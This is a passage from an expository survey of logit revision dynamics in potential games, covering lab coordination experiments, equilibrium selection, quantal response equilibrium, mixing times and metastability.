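To measure errors, researchers need to know what each person should have chosen, which is easiest in a laboratory. Mäs and Helbing (2020), in *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions*, placed students in groups of 20 on a computer network. Each student had four neighbours and chose red or blue in each of 150 rounds. Students earned one unit for each neighbour who chose the same colour and a bonus of P for choosing their favoured colour, which was red for half of them and blue for the rest. They saw their neighbours' last choices but did not know anyone else's payoffs or the shape of the network.

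Across two experiments with 260 participants, 96% of choices were best responses to the neighbours' previous colours. Mistakes were rarer when they reduced the payoff more, a pattern that a fixed error rate cannot reproduce. The best-fitting logit rule had β = 1.5 per unit of payoff. Under that rule, the probability of a mistake is 18% when it reduces the payoff by one unit, 1.1% when it reduces it by three, and 0.06% when it reduces it by five.

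The game has an exact potential, equal to the number of links whose ends match plus P for each person who chooses her favoured colour. In the first experiment, participants had two neighbours of each type. With P = 1, the potential is 50 if everyone picks one colour and 40 if everyone picks her own favourite. With P = 3, the values are 70 and 80. All three groups with P = 1 soon agreed on a single colour, and all three with P = 3 stayed mixed. Best response without errors predicts mixed colours in both cases if everyone begins with her favourite, so the rare mistakes mattered. The groups ended up at whichever of the two profiles had the higher potential, but this was not a test of the Gibbs formula because everyone revised at once.

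In the second experiment, all of a participant's neighbours favoured the other colour. If all participants start with their favourite and then respond to the colours they last saw, they all switch every round and never match their neighbours. Logit revision at β = 1.5 predicts that this continues for all 150 rounds when P = 1. The participants soon stopped alternating and agreed on a colour. Mäs and Helbing attribute this to systematic departures from best response, since people could see that their neighbours kept alternating. The result is evidence against the assumption that people expect others to repeat their last choice, but it is little evidence about how errors vary with the payoff lost.

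Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of “noise” in coordination games*, analysed the individual choices from these experiments. They confirmed that people deviated less often when deviating would lose them more payoff. They also found little sign that deviations clustered in time or among neighbours, which supports modelling the shocks as new and independent for each choice. But logit revision with a common β does not allow for two other findings. People differed in how often they deviated, and their deviation rates varied with their recent payoffs in a way that suggested trial and error.

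### Errors with a purpose

Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, obtained results less favourable to logit. They ran 12 sessions in Hong Kong, each with 20 students and 200 rounds. Each participant interacted with all the others and wanted to match their actions, but group A preferred that everyone choose action a, while group B preferred b. Participants knew the payoffs of both groups and learned after each round how many people had chosen each action.

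This game also has an exact potential, because any two players affect each other's incentives equally. In one version, with 15 people in group A and 5 in group B, the potential is 4.40 if everyone plays b and 4.10 if everyone plays a. Logit therefore selects b as noise vanishes, while Lim and Neary note that a fixed error rate selects a. No experiment can run long enough to observe that limit, so they studied individual errors instead.

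More than 92% of choices were best responses to the previous round. The likelihood of a deviation depended on the payoff from the best response but not on the payoff from the deviation. Under logit, both payoffs should matter equally, in opposite directions. This counts against logit, but not decisively, because the two payoffs are hard to separate. For a given group, game and best response, both depend only on how many others play action a, and one always rises as the other falls. Their separate effects can be seen only by comparing different groups, actions or games, which may also differ in other ways.

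Deviations also tended to favour the deviator's own group. When a was the best response, members of group A deviated between 1.4% and 6.5% of the time, depending on the game, and members of group B between 18% and 35%. Logit predicts some gap, because members of group B lose less by deviating from a. In the first game, if everyone else plays a, the losses are 0.57 for group A and 0.33 for group B. A value of β that matches group A's error rate of 2.25% then implies an error rate of about 10% for group B, but the actual rate was 21%. This calculation is rough because other participants did not always play a, but some participants wrote in exit surveys that they had deviated to signal their unhappiness with the current outcome, so deliberate deviations probably explain at least part of the gap.

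People who had just deviated did so again about half the time, compared with 3% to 4% of those who had just played a best response. With new shocks at each revision, a player's last error should not affect the next one. But differences in precision between people could produce much of this pattern. Suppose one person in eight deviates half the time and the others 1.5% of the time, with each choice independent of the last. Then 7.6% of choices are deviations, which matches the experiment's average, and the rate is 42% after a deviation and 5% after a best response. Either explanation is a problem for the Gibbs formula, because persistent intentions violate the assumption of new shocks and unequal precision usually makes the process irreversible.

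Deviations also became less common over the 200 rounds, so a single β cannot describe the whole session. A model could let β rise as people learn, but the process would then have no fixed stationary distribution.

The results may differ from those of the ring experiments because participants had different information. People who knew the others' payoffs and saw the whole group's choices had more reason to think that a costly protest could influence the group. Participants on the ring had no information about what their neighbours wanted.

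Intentional errors can change long-run predictions even when their frequency depends on the payoff lost. Hwang, Lim and colleagues (2018), in *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, study logit choice in coordination games with and without a bias towards intentional errors. With the bias, the long-run norm is the egalitarian bargaining solution, which equalises the two sides' gains. Without it, the norm is what they call the logit bargaining solution. Newton cites this work and both sets of experiments above as support for best response with a partly intentional component.

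*Coordination with Cognitive Noise* (2021) attributes roughly half of the observed noise in strategic behaviour to errors in how people perceive payoffs. It also reports that the frequency of coordination depends on the distribution from which the experimenters draw the games. Under the logit rule with a fixed β, only the payoffs of the current game matter. But people with limited attention have reason to adapt to the payoffs they usually encounter, much as Matějka and McKay's decision maker favours actions that usually do well. A β estimated from one collection of games may therefore predict behaviour poorly when the same people face another collection, even if the two collections share some games.

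## How the Gibbs distribution relates to Nash and quantal response equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium nobody makes mistakes, so the natural comparison is with the Gibbs distribution of players who hardly ever make any.

### Vanishing noise

Let x* be a profile with the highest potential and x a profile with a lower one. Under the Gibbs distribution,

π(x)/π(x*) = exp(−β(Φ(x*) − Φ(x))),

which goes to zero as β grows. In the limit, the maximisers of Φ have all the probability, in equal shares if there are several. Each of them is a Nash equilibrium, since no player can raise Φ by switching alone. Every other equilibrium loses all its probability, even if all players would lose by leaving it.

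| β | (A,A) | Both mismatched profiles | (B,B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | 0.203 | 0.246 | 0.551 |
| 1 | 0.110 | 0.081 | 0.810 |
| 3 | 0.002 | less than 0.001 | 0.997 |

As β rises, a profile gains probability only while its potential is above the current average. In the coordination game, the average potential at β = 0 is 1, which equals the potential of (A,A). The average is higher for any positive β, so the probability of (A,A) falls as β increases from 0, even though both players are better off there.

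### Risk dominance and welfare

The coin-toss test for risk dominance works only in symmetric games. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026) gives the general definition for two players with two actions each. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses, where each player's loss is what they would lose by being the only one to deviate. In the coordination game, the products are 1 × 1 at (A,A) and 3 × 3 at (B,B), so (B,B) is risk-dominant.

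If such a game has an exact potential, the potential maximiser is always risk-dominant. Let the losses be a₁ and a₂ at (A,A), and b₁ and b₂ at (B,B). If player 1 leaves (B,B) first and player 2 follows, the potential falls by b₁ and then rises by a₂. If player 2 goes first, it falls by b₂ and then rises by a₁. Hence

Φ(A,A) − Φ(B,B) = a₂ − b₁ = a₁ − b₂.

When this is positive, a₂ > b₁ and a₁ > b₂, so a₁a₂ > b₁b₂. Without an exact potential, logit players with vanishing noise may not end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium. In the earlier game, matching on A gives payoffs of 2 and 2, and matching on B gives 1 and 10. The products are 4 and 10, so (B,B) is risk-dominant, but logit players end up at (A,A) as the noise vanishes.

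The Gibbs distribution does not depend on welfare, because payments that a player cannot influence leave the potential unchanged. If each player in the coordination game received an extra 100 whenever the other played A, (A,A) would give each player 105, but very precise players would still spend nearly all their time at (B,B).

A joint-effort game shows the same conflict in a larger group. Each of n people chooses an effort between 0 and 10, and each person's payoff is the lowest effort in the group minus c times her own effort, where c is between 0 and 1. Any common effort level is a Nash equilibrium, and everyone does best when all choose 10. The potential is the lowest effort minus c times the total effort, which equals e(1 − nc) when everyone chooses e. It is highest at full effort if c is below 1/n and at zero effort if c is above 1/n. With c = 0.3, a pair therefore ends up at 10 as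 the noise vanishes, but a group of four ends up at 0, where each person gets 0 instead of the 7 she would get if everyone chose 10.

### The potential maximiser as a prediction

Monderer and Shapley suggested that the global maximiser of the potential might deserve special status among a game's equilibria, and Blume and Durlauf see the revision process as justifying this idea. The approach is attractive because it gives one answer, wherever the players start. Game theorists had long tried to narrow down equilibria by imagining small mistakes. Blume points out that in that older literature the players only imagine the mistakes, whereas here real shocks move the group from one equilibrium to another.

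Some evidence supports it. In laboratory versions of the effort game, people choose lower efforts when effort costs more, although the cost does not change the set of equilibria. The groups in Mäs and Helbing's first ring experiment also ended up at whichever of two profiles had the higher potential.

But the zero-noise limit may be a poor guide to how people with ordinary amounts of noise behave. At β = 0.5, the players are at (B,B) only slightly more than half the time. A large group may also take impractically long to reach the selected equilibrium. Which equilibrium is selected depends on how mistakes arise. Sandholm (2010), in *Orders of limits for stationary distributions, stochastic dominance, and stochastic stability*, cites a 1996 result by Bergin and Lipman that if the probability of a mistake may depend in any way on current play, no general selection result holds.

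Attitudes to risk matter too. In the model of Mohammadi and colleagues, each member of a large population meets a random opponent, so a person who revises does not know what payoff she will get. She values an uncertain payoff R at

(1/θ) log E[exp(θR)],

where E is the expected value. A positive θ means that she likes risk, and a negative θ that she dislikes it. Under logit choice, a game like the stag hunt has one critical θ. Above it, vanishing noise selects the equilibrium that pays everyone more, and below it the one with the better worst case, provided the population is large enough. For the payoffs used here the critical value is about 0.57. Someone with that θ would value a coin toss between 5 and 0 at about 3.9 instead of 2.5, so only a strong taste for risk would bring this population to hunt stag. When two players simply respond to each other's current action, there is no uncertainty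 about the payoff and θ has no effect.

I would therefore treat the potential maximiser as a reasonable default prediction for small groups that play for a long time and make errors roughly as the logit rule describes.

### Quantal response equilibrium

In *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) define an equilibrium in which players choose noisily. Each player has a mixed strategy, which gives a probability for each of her actions. She knows the others' mixed strategies, works out the expected payoff of each of her actions, and makes a noisy choice among them. The strategies form a quantal response equilibrium if each player's noisy choice has the probabilities given by her mixed strategy. McKelvey and Palfrey prove that one always exists, whereas a game without an exact potential has no Gibbs distribution derived from its payoffs.

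In the coordination game, if the other player chooses A with probability p, then A is worth 4p − 3 more than B on average. With logit choice, the equilibrium condition is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(β(3 − 4p))).

At β = 1 the only solution is p = 0.059. Under the Gibbs distribution with the same β, each player plays A with probability 0.150.

| Profile at β = 1 | Gibbs distribution | Quantal response equilibrium |
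|---|---|---|
| (A,A) | 0.110 | 0.004 |
| Each mismatched profile | 0.040 | 0.056 |
| (B,B) | 0.810 | 0.885 |

The gap arises because the players respond to different information. In the revision process, a player who sees the other hunting stag joins in with probability 0.731, so one mistake often leads to a spell at (A,A). In a quantal response equilibrium, the players act independently, and each responds to the other's low probability of hunting stag without seeing the other's action. If a player knew only that the other hunts stag 15% of the time, she would do so with probability 0.083. The other player would respond to that lower figure, and both probabilities would settle at 0.059.

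Simultaneous revision also makes the players' actions independent, but it does not produce this equilibrium. Each player still plays A 15% of the time because each responds to the other's last action, not to an average.

The Gibbs distribution and logit quantal response equilibrium share an objective, average potential plus 1/β times entropy. The Gibbs distribution maximises it over all joint distributions, and the logit quantal response equilibria are exactly its stationary points when only independent mixed strategies are allowed. In the coordination game at β = 1, the objective is 3.211 under the Gibbs distribution and 3.108 at the equilibrium. Anderson, Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Minimum-effort coordination games*, call such an objective a stochastic potential. They show that the effort game has a unique logit equilibrium, which maximises the stochastic potential, and that the limit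 as noise vanishes is analogous to risk dominance.

Which concept suits a situation depends on what people can observe. The revision process better describes neighbours who see each other's choices every day, while quantal response equilibrium better describes strangers who meet once and know only how people usually behave. In both cases, the form of the errors has to be fixed in advance. Otherwise, as *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proves, quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour in any game, even under strong restrictions on the shocks. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey respond by placing axioms directly on the choice probabilities, including continuity and positive probability for every action. The logit rule with a common β leaves only one number to fit, so data can contradict it.

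### When the logit equilibrium is unique

The Gibbs distribution is unique at every β, but a game may have several quantal response equilibria. In the coordination game, the right side of the equilibrium condition rises with p at the rate 4βp(1 − p), which is at most β. If β is below 1, the right side rises more slowly than p, so the two sides can be equal at only one value of p.

Wang (2026), in *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points*, proves a general version of this argument. Let x be the vector of choice probabilities and let the payoffs be Wx + b, where W is a matrix and b a vector. Let L be the largest factor by which W can stretch a change in x, considering only changes that keep the sum of x at 1 and ignoring any amount that W adds equally to all payoffs. If βL < 2, there is exactly one equilibrium, and repeated logit responses converge to it from any starting point.

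For the coordination game L is 2, so Wang's condition guarantees uniqueness for β below 1. An older condition, which requires β times the full norm of W to be below 1, guarantees it only for β below 0.15. The constant 2 in Wang's condition cannot be raised for all games, because a symmetric game with two actions loses uniqueness exactly at that bound. The coordination game is lopsided in favour of B, and its extra equilibria appear only at about β = 3.59.

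At β = 4 the game has three quantal response equilibria, in which each player hunts stag (A) with probability p = 0.000006, 0.867 or 0.972. The Gibbs distribution gives A a probability of 0.0003. As β grows, the three solutions approach the game's three Nash equilibria, in which both players choose B, each chooses A with probability 3/4, or both choose A. McKelvey and Palfrey show that the logit form selects one Nash equilibrium in almost every game if we start from random choice at β = 0 and follow the solution continuously as β rises. In this coordination game the path leads to (B,B), where the Gibbs distribution also concentrates as β grows.

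### Large populations

Quantal response equilibrium becomes relevant to the revision process when each player has many opponents, because the average of their current actions is then close to what she would expect. Take Blume and Durlauf's conformity model, where h is a person's private preference for +1 over −1 and J is her wish to match the average of the others, and let each of N people interact with everyone else. If A is +1, the coordination game is the case h = −1/2 and J = 1. All profiles with k people at +1 have the same potential Φₖ, and there are N!/(k!(N − k)!) of them, so the probability of observing k is proportional to

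N!/(k!(N − k)!) × exp(βΦₖ).

Let m be the average action. For large N, the logarithm of this expression, divided by N, is approximately

β(hm + Jm²/2) + H(m),

where H(m) is the entropy of a single choice with mean m. The potential draws the population towards agreement, while entropy draws it towards an even split, which many more profiles produce. The slope of the expression is zero when

m = tanh β(h + Jm),

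where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. With m = 2p − 1, this is the condition for a logit quantal response equilibrium. At β = 1, the share of people playing A under the Gibbs distribution is 0.150 in a population of two and 0.065 in a population of ten, and it approaches 0.059 as the population grows.

Because of entropy, an equilibrium can be the most likely single profile and still have a tiny probability. With 1,000 people at β = 1, everyone playing B is more likely than any other single profile, but its probability is below 10⁻²⁰, because usually about 59 people play A and there are a huge number of ways to choose them. At β = 3, everyone plays B about 88% of the time.

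The same equation governs the short run. People who revise when the average action is m choose actions that average tanh β(h + Jm), so m moves towards that value:

ṁ = tanh β(h + Jm) − m,

where ṁ is the rate of change of m when each person revises once per unit of time on average. Blume and Durlauf state that over any fixed period, the path of a sufficiently large population stays as close to the solution of this equation as we like.

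The rest points of the equation are the quantal response equilibria. At β = 4, a population that starts with more than 86.7% stag hunters moves to 97.2%, and one that starts below 86.7% moves to almost no stag hunters. The short-run path of a large population therefore depends on where it starts. If people also differ in their private preferences, there may be more rest points. Blume and Durlauf find up to 2n + 1 when h takes n different values.

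The starting point does not matter in the long run. With 100 people at β = 4, the Gibbs distribution makes states near all-hare more than 10¹⁷⁰ times as likely as states near 97.2% stag. The expression with potential and entropy has a local peak at each stable rest point, and a small difference in height per person becomes very large when multiplied by N. Entropy is the same for m and −m, so whenever J is positive and h is not zero, the higher peak is on the side that h favours.

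If h = 0 and βJ > 1, the equation has rest points at 0 and at two opposite values. The long-run average of m is then 0, an even split, but the population spends nearly all its time near the two opposite values, half of that time near each.

### Why the order of limits matters

Suppose a large population starts with 90% stag hunters at β = 4. If we let N go to infinity first and then time, the equation for ṁ holds at all times, and the share of stag hunters settles at 97.2%. If we take the limits in the opposite order, the Gibbs distribution concentrates on states where nearly everyone hunts hare. Blume therefore calls it ill-founded to justify deterministic models as the large-population limit of noisy ones.

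Two rules can even produce the same short-run behavior but different long-run behavior. In an example from Sandholm, one action always pays 2 and the other pays 1 + 2x, where x is the share of people who choose it. Each person observes someone else at random and copies that person with a probability proportional to the other's payoff under one rule, and to 4 minus her own payoff under the other. In the short run, a large population follows the same equation under both rules. But if one player for each action never switches, copying successful people leads in the long run to the action that always pays 2, while copying out of dissatisfaction leads everyone else to the other action, which then pays 3. The long-run results differ because the stationary distribution depends on the ratio of the switching rates in the two directions, while short-run behavior depends on their difference.

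The order in which noise vanishes and the population grows matters less under logit choice. For games with two actions, Sandholm proves that noisy best-response rules, including those with logit choice, normal shocks or fixed error rates, select the same outcome whichever limit is taken first, or if both are taken together.

At a given noise level, entropy can still reverse the selection. In the earlier game, hunting hare gives a payoff of 2 and hunting stag gives s times the square of the share hunting stag. At s = 6.2, vanishing noise selects stag, but at β = 1 a very large population spends almost all its time with about 13% hunting stag. A mistake lowers a player's payoff by about 2 when most people hunt hare and by about 4 when most hunt stag, so mistakes are more common near all-hare, and many more profiles contribute to the probability of that region.

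Under imitation, the order of the large-population and small-noise limits can change the prediction completely. Sandholm, in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, considers a game whose only equilibrium has two thirds of the population playing one of two actions. People copy others at a rate proportional to the others' payoffs, and also switch at random at a small rate ε. With ε = 0.1 and 10,000 people, the share playing that action stays close to 63%. With ε = 10⁻⁷ and 100 people, everyone plays the same action 83% of the time, because once they all do, only a random switch can bring back the other action. The prediction is two thirds if the population grows to infinity before ε goes to zero, and unanimity if the order is reversed. Sandholm thinks the large-population limit is usually the relevant one in economics, where random switches are not that rare.

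## How long the process takes to reach the Gibbs distribution

The Gibbs distribution describes a group's behaviour only if the group revises often enough to get near it. Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2012), in *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games*, point out that a slow process is away from its stationary distribution most of the time, so that distribution has little relevance. Suppose the two hunters of the coordination game start at (A,A) with β = 10 and make one revision a day between them. In the long run they will be at (B,B) more than 99.9999% of the time, but on average it will take 60 years before either leaves (A,A).

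### Mixing time

The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum, over all profiles, of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. The mixing time is the smallest number of revisions after which the distribution of the current profile is within distance 1/4 of the stationary distribution, whatever the starting profile. The threshold of 1/4 is a convention. After ten mixing times, the distance is below 0.001.

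At (A,A), the revising player switches to B with probability 1/(1 + exp(β)), so the expected number of revisions until a player switches is 1 + exp(β). At (B,B), the expected number is 1 + exp(3β).

| β | Gibbs probability of (B,B) | Revisions to leave (A,A) | Revisions to leave (B,B) | Mixing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.0% | 3.7 | 21 | 8 |
| 3 | 99.7% | 21 | 8,104 | 59 |
| 5 | 99.995% | 149 | 3.3 million | 415 |
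| 10 | more than 99.9999% | 22,027 | 1.1 × 10¹³ | about 61,000 |

With less noise, the Gibbs distribution puts more probability on (B,B), but the process takes longer to reach that distribution. Raising β from 3 to 10 adds less than 0.3 percentage points to the probability of (B,B) and makes the mixing time about a thousand times longer.

If the players start at (A,A), which is the slowest start, then at every revision after the first the distance to the Gibbs distribution shrinks by the factor

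1 − ½ [1/(1 + exp(β)) + 1/(1 + exp(3β))].

For large β the second fraction is negligible, and the mixing time is about 2.8 exp(β). The very long time needed to leave (B,B) does not increase the mixing time, because the Gibbs distribution puts nearly all its probability on (B,B).

The starting profile matters when both equilibria are equally hard to leave, a case that Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues analyze in *Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games*. If a lone deviation loses 3 at either equilibrium, the mixing time is of order exp(3β), because a pair that starts at one equilibrium takes that long to become about equally likely to be at either. A pair that starts mismatched is close to the stationary distribution after a single revision, but the mixing time is defined by the worst starting profile.

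### The height of the barrier

In larger games, the lowest potential on the way between two equilibria plays the role of the mismatched profiles. Suppose profile y has at least as high a potential as profile x. Among the routes from x to y that make one switch at a time, consider the one whose lowest potential is highest. The barrier from x to y is the drop from Φ(x) to that lowest potential. Let ζ be the largest such barrier in the game. In the coordination game ζ = 1, the drop from (A,A) to a mismatched profile.

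Auletta and colleagues prove that in any potential game with ζ > 0, the mixing time grows like exp(βζ) as β increases. More exactly, its logarithm divided by βζ approaches 1.

The lower bound comes from a bottleneck argument. For any set of profiles with at most half of the stationary probability, the mixing time is at least a quarter of the set's stationary probability divided by the probability flow out of it per step. For the set containing only (A,A), this bound is (1 + exp(β))/4, or 37 revisions at β = 5, while the true mixing time is 415.

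The result holds for a fixed game as β grows, so it can omit factors that are large when β is moderate and there are many players. The proof of the upper bound uses a bound of n·k²ⁿ⁺¹·exp(βζ) on a closely related measure of convergence time, where n is the number of players and k the number of actions. With 20 players and two actions each, the factor in front of the exponential is about 4 × 10¹³.

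A second bound holds at every β and has no such factor. If R is the difference between the highest and lowest potential, the mixing time is at most

2nk exp(βR) (log 4 + βR + n log k).

The bound uses the whole range of the potential, R, instead of the barrier, which is often much smaller. In the coordination game R is 3, so at β = 5 the bound is about 465 million revisions. Auletta and colleagues construct games in which βR is nevertheless the correct exponent for large β. They leave open whether a single formula could be accurate at every β.

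### Games where convergence is fast

Even when players choose at random, the process depends on its starting profile until nearly everyone has revised. With 20 players, it takes 72 revisions on average for everyone to revise at least once. With n players, this average grows like n log n.

Auletta and colleagues prove that n log n is also enough, up to a constant factor, when β is below c/(nL) for some fixed c < 1, where L is the largest change in potential from a single switch. They run two copies of the process side by side, with the same player revising in both and the same random number deciding her choice. Suppose the copies differ in one player's action. With probability 1/n that player revises next, and since the others' actions agree, she makes the same choice in both copies and the difference disappears. If someone else revises, she may choose differently in the two copies, but at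 such a low β this happens with probability below c/n, so differences disappear faster than they appear.

The condition is very conservative. For the coordination game it requires β < 1/6, although the mixing time is only 8 at β = 1.

If every player has a dominant action, the mixing time stays bounded however large β becomes. An action is dominant if no other action ever gives a higher payoff, whatever the other players do. A player with a dominant action chooses it with probability at least 1/k at every revision, for every β. So once everyone has revised, all players are at their dominant actions with probability at least 1/kⁿ, wherever they started. Auletta and colleagues use this to derive a bound of order kⁿ n log n on the mixing time, which holds with or without a potential. When all players revise simultaneously, they obtain a bound of order kⁿ, which is also independent of β.

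In the prisoner's dilemma, very precise players need about three revisions, since by then both have revised with probability 3/4. But the factor kⁿ is sometimes unavoidable. In one such game, every player gets 0 if all choose action 0, and −1 otherwise. Action 0 is dominant, but a player's choice affects the payoff only when all the others have already chosen 0. Otherwise the revising player chooses uniformly at random. With 20 players and two actions, the mixing time is at least 262,000 revisions when β is large. This example depends on the ties between actions' payoffs. If the dominant action were always better by some fixed margin, precise players would pick it nearly every time, and about n log n revisions would be enough.

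### The shape of the network

Suppose every hunter in a network has K neighbours, everyone is hunting stag, and a group S then switches to hare. The potential falls by

2 × (number of links between S and the rest) − K × (number of hunters in S).

On a ring, one hare hunter has two links to the rest, so the potential falls by 4 − 2 = 2. Two adjacent hare hunters also have two links to the rest, so the drop is 4 − 4 = 0. With three or more in a row, the potential is above its starting value. The barrier is therefore 2 on a ring of any size.

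If 20 hunters all interact with one another, the drop grows until five have switched, when it reaches 2 × 75 − 19 × 5 = 55. This is larger than on the ring partly because each hunter has more at stake with 19 neighbours than with two. Dividing each hunter's payoff by her number of neighbours lowers the barrier to 1 on the ring and 2.9 in the fully connected group. But the fully connected group's barrier still grows in proportion to its size, while the ring's stays at 1.

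*Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models* (Montanari and Saberi, 2008) generalises this calculation to any network. It studies the time until everyone first plays the risk-dominant action, starting from the worst profile. The slowest part of the network determines this time. For large β, the logarithm of the time is proportional to β times a number derived from the tilted cutwidth. If players switch one at a time in some order, the number of links between switched and unswitched players reaches some maximum along the way. The cutwidth is the smallest such maximum over all orders. The tilted version subtracts an amount for each player who has switched, because the risk-dominant action has an advantage.

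This number stays bounded as the network grows if players are linked only to others nearby on a line, a grid or any other arrangement in a fixed number of dimensions. Montanari and Saberi explain why using a grid where each player adopts the new action if at least two of her four neighbours have. A rectangular block of adopters cannot grow without mistakes. But if one player just outside an edge adopts by mistake, her neighbours along that edge can follow, adding a whole row to the block. Mistakes also erode the block, but a large enough block grows faster than it erodes.

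In a random network where everyone has K neighbours, the number usually grows in proportion to the number of players, so the time grows exponentially. This happens because any small group has too many links to outsiders for its members to keep playing a different strategy. For the stag hunt payoffs, their theorem's condition holds when K is at least 5. A ring where everyone is linked to the three nearest people on each side converges quickly, while a random network with K = 6 does not, even though both have the same number of links. Adding random long-range links to a grid can also slow convergence, depending on how quickly such links become rarer with distance.

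These results concern first arrival with vanishing noise, which is different from mixing. For a ring where neither action is risk-dominant and a player loses d for each neighbour they fail to match, Auletta and colleagues give an upper bound on the mixing time of order exp(2dβ) n log n, valid at every β, and a lower bound of order exp(2dβ). These bounds differ by a factor of n log n, and the gap is wider on general networks. *Decentralized Dynamics for Finite Opinion Games* (2013), which studies people choosing opinions in a social network, shows that convergence takes polynomial time if β is below roughly log n divided by the cutwidth, and longer than any polynomial if β is above roughly n log n divided by the cutwidth. Neither result covers values of β between these thresholds.

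### Long stays near one equilibrium

A process that is far from its stationary distribution may still be predictable. At β = 5, if the hunters start at (A,A), the forecast "they are at (A,A)" stays within a total variation distance of 1/4 of the process's actual distribution for 84 revisions. The Gibbs distribution comes within that distance only after 415 revisions.

Physicists call such temporary stability metastability. In their work on coordination games, Auletta and colleagues call a distribution metastable if a process that starts from it stays within a distance ε of it for at least T steps. They also define a pseudo-mixing time, the number of steps the process takes to get within ε of the distribution from a given set of starting profiles. A natural candidate for a metastable distribution is the Gibbs distribution restricted to a set of profiles that is hard to leave. One step moves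 this restricted distribution by a distance equal to the share of its probability that leaves the set.

When everyone's payoff is an average over all the others, the large stag-hunting populations described earlier have such a state at β = 4, with about 97% hunting stag. It lasts about 15,000 revisions (150 per person) in a population of 100, but on the order of 10¹³ revisions (more than ten billion per person) in a population of 1,000. For the larger population, the Gibbs distribution is useless as a forecast, and the rest points of the deterministic equation are a better guide.

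Auletta and colleagues prove a similar result for n players who all want to match one another and have no preference between the two actions. If β is at least c log n / n for a large enough constant c, and one action starts with a sufficiently large majority, then everyone is almost certainly playing that action from about n⁴ revisions until about nᶜ⁻² revisions, even though the Gibbs distribution gives the two unanimous profiles equal probability. According to Montanari and Saberi, Glenn Ellison had already concluded in 1993, from a model with fixed error rates, that history determines the outcome when everyone interacts with everyone, and that evolutionary forces may determine it when people interact with a few neighbours.

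Ferraioli and Ventre, in *Metastability of the Logit Dynamics for Asymptotically Well-Behaved Potential Games*, show that this pattern extends to potential games that behave consistently as players are added, meaning that the time needed to leave a set of profiles does not alternate between polynomial and longer. They sort the profiles into sets that are hard to leave but quick to mix within, and profiles that the process soon leaves. For every starting profile, they show that some distribution describes the process accurately for longer than any polynomial in n. The process reaches this distribution in polynomial time if β is not too large compared with the inverse of the largest change in potential from one switch. Some consistency condition is necessary, because an earlier version of the work, *Metastability of Asymptotically Well-Behaved Potential Games*, constructs a potential game without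 such distributions. When β is very large, players are close to best responders, and a general guarantee of speed is not possible because finding a Nash equilibrium of a potential game can be computationally intractable.

### Guarantees for a finite number of revisions

Engineers usually care more about reaching a good profile by a certain time than about the whole distribution. In *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games*, Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024) ask how many revisions bring the expected potential within ε of its maximum. "Efficient" here means maximizing the potential, so the efficient equilibrium in the coordination game is (B,B).

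Their theorem covers games with at least four actions per player and a potential between 0 and 1. Let Δ be the gap between the highest potential and the next highest value. The proof first makes β large enough for the Gibbs distribution to have an average potential within ε/2 of the maximum, which takes a β of roughly log(kⁿ/ε)/max(ε, Δ). It then waits until the process is close to that distribution, for which

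(25n²k⁵/16π²) exp(4β) (log log kⁿ + log β + 2 log(4/ε))

revisions are enough.

For a fixed gap Δ, the bound is polynomial in k and 1/ε, whereas earlier bounds for special classes of games were exponential in 1/ε. The degree of the polynomial can be high, because substituting the required β into exp(4β) gives (kⁿ/ε)^(4/Δ). Maddux and colleagues leave out the 4 in their summary. With Δ = 0.5, making ε ten times smaller multiplies the bound by about 10⁸. If ε is larger than Δ, ε replaces Δ in the exponent, and the bound is again exponential in 1/ε.

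The bound is also exponential in the number of players, n. Maddux and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable in general, since finding the maximum of an arbitrary potential is computationally hard. If the players are interchangeable, only the number choosing each action matters, and a modified revision rule has a bound polynomial in n.

The formula greatly overestimates actual waiting times. For a game with two players, four actions each (16 profiles), a single best profile, Δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, it requires β = 12.7 and about 10²⁶ revisions. At the same β, the older bound of Auletta and colleagues, based on the range of the potential, guarantees the same closeness to the Gibbs distribution after about 10⁸ revisions. The newer method, however, extends to other revision rules. When players compare their current action with only one random alternative, the bound grows by a factor of just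 8. The method also covers small errors in observed payoffs and occasional random choices. Maddux and colleagues leave lower bounds to future work, so nobody knows how much of the remaining exponent is necessary.

A designer who cannot make agents more precise may be able to give them more neighbours. *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality* shows that in a stag hunt on a network, adding links raises the stationary probability of the profile with the highest potential. For networks where everyone has K neighbours, it also gives a value of β that guarantees this profile a chosen probability. With the payoffs used here, n hunters all hunt hare with probability at least 1 − η if β is at least

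(1/K) log(q/(1 − q)), where q = (1 − η)^(1/n).

For 20 hunters and a probability of 90%, the formula gives a precision of 2.62 on a ring and 0.28 if everyone interacts with everyone. Calculating the Gibbs distribution directly shows that 0.90 and 0.092 are enough, so the formula overestimates the necessary precision by a factor of about three, but it correctly predicts the effect of adding neighbours.

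The formula describes only the stationary distribution, and the extra precision can make the process take longer to reach it. If all 20 hunters interact with one another and start by hunting stag, they take about 7,400 revisions to reach the all-hare profile at β = 0.28, because roughly five of them must switch to hare at about the same time. At β = 0.092 they don't need to switch together, and somewhat over a hundred revisions are enough. On the ring, they reach the all-hare profile in fewer than 500 revisions even at β = 2.62, because a single hare hunter's neighbour usually switches to hare before the hunter switches back to stag.

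## Application to the formation of networks

So far the players have chosen actions on a fixed network. If they choose their links instead, the action profile is itself a network. The Gibbs distribution then gives the long-run probability of every network they could form, and economists use it to infer the players' payoffs from an observed network.

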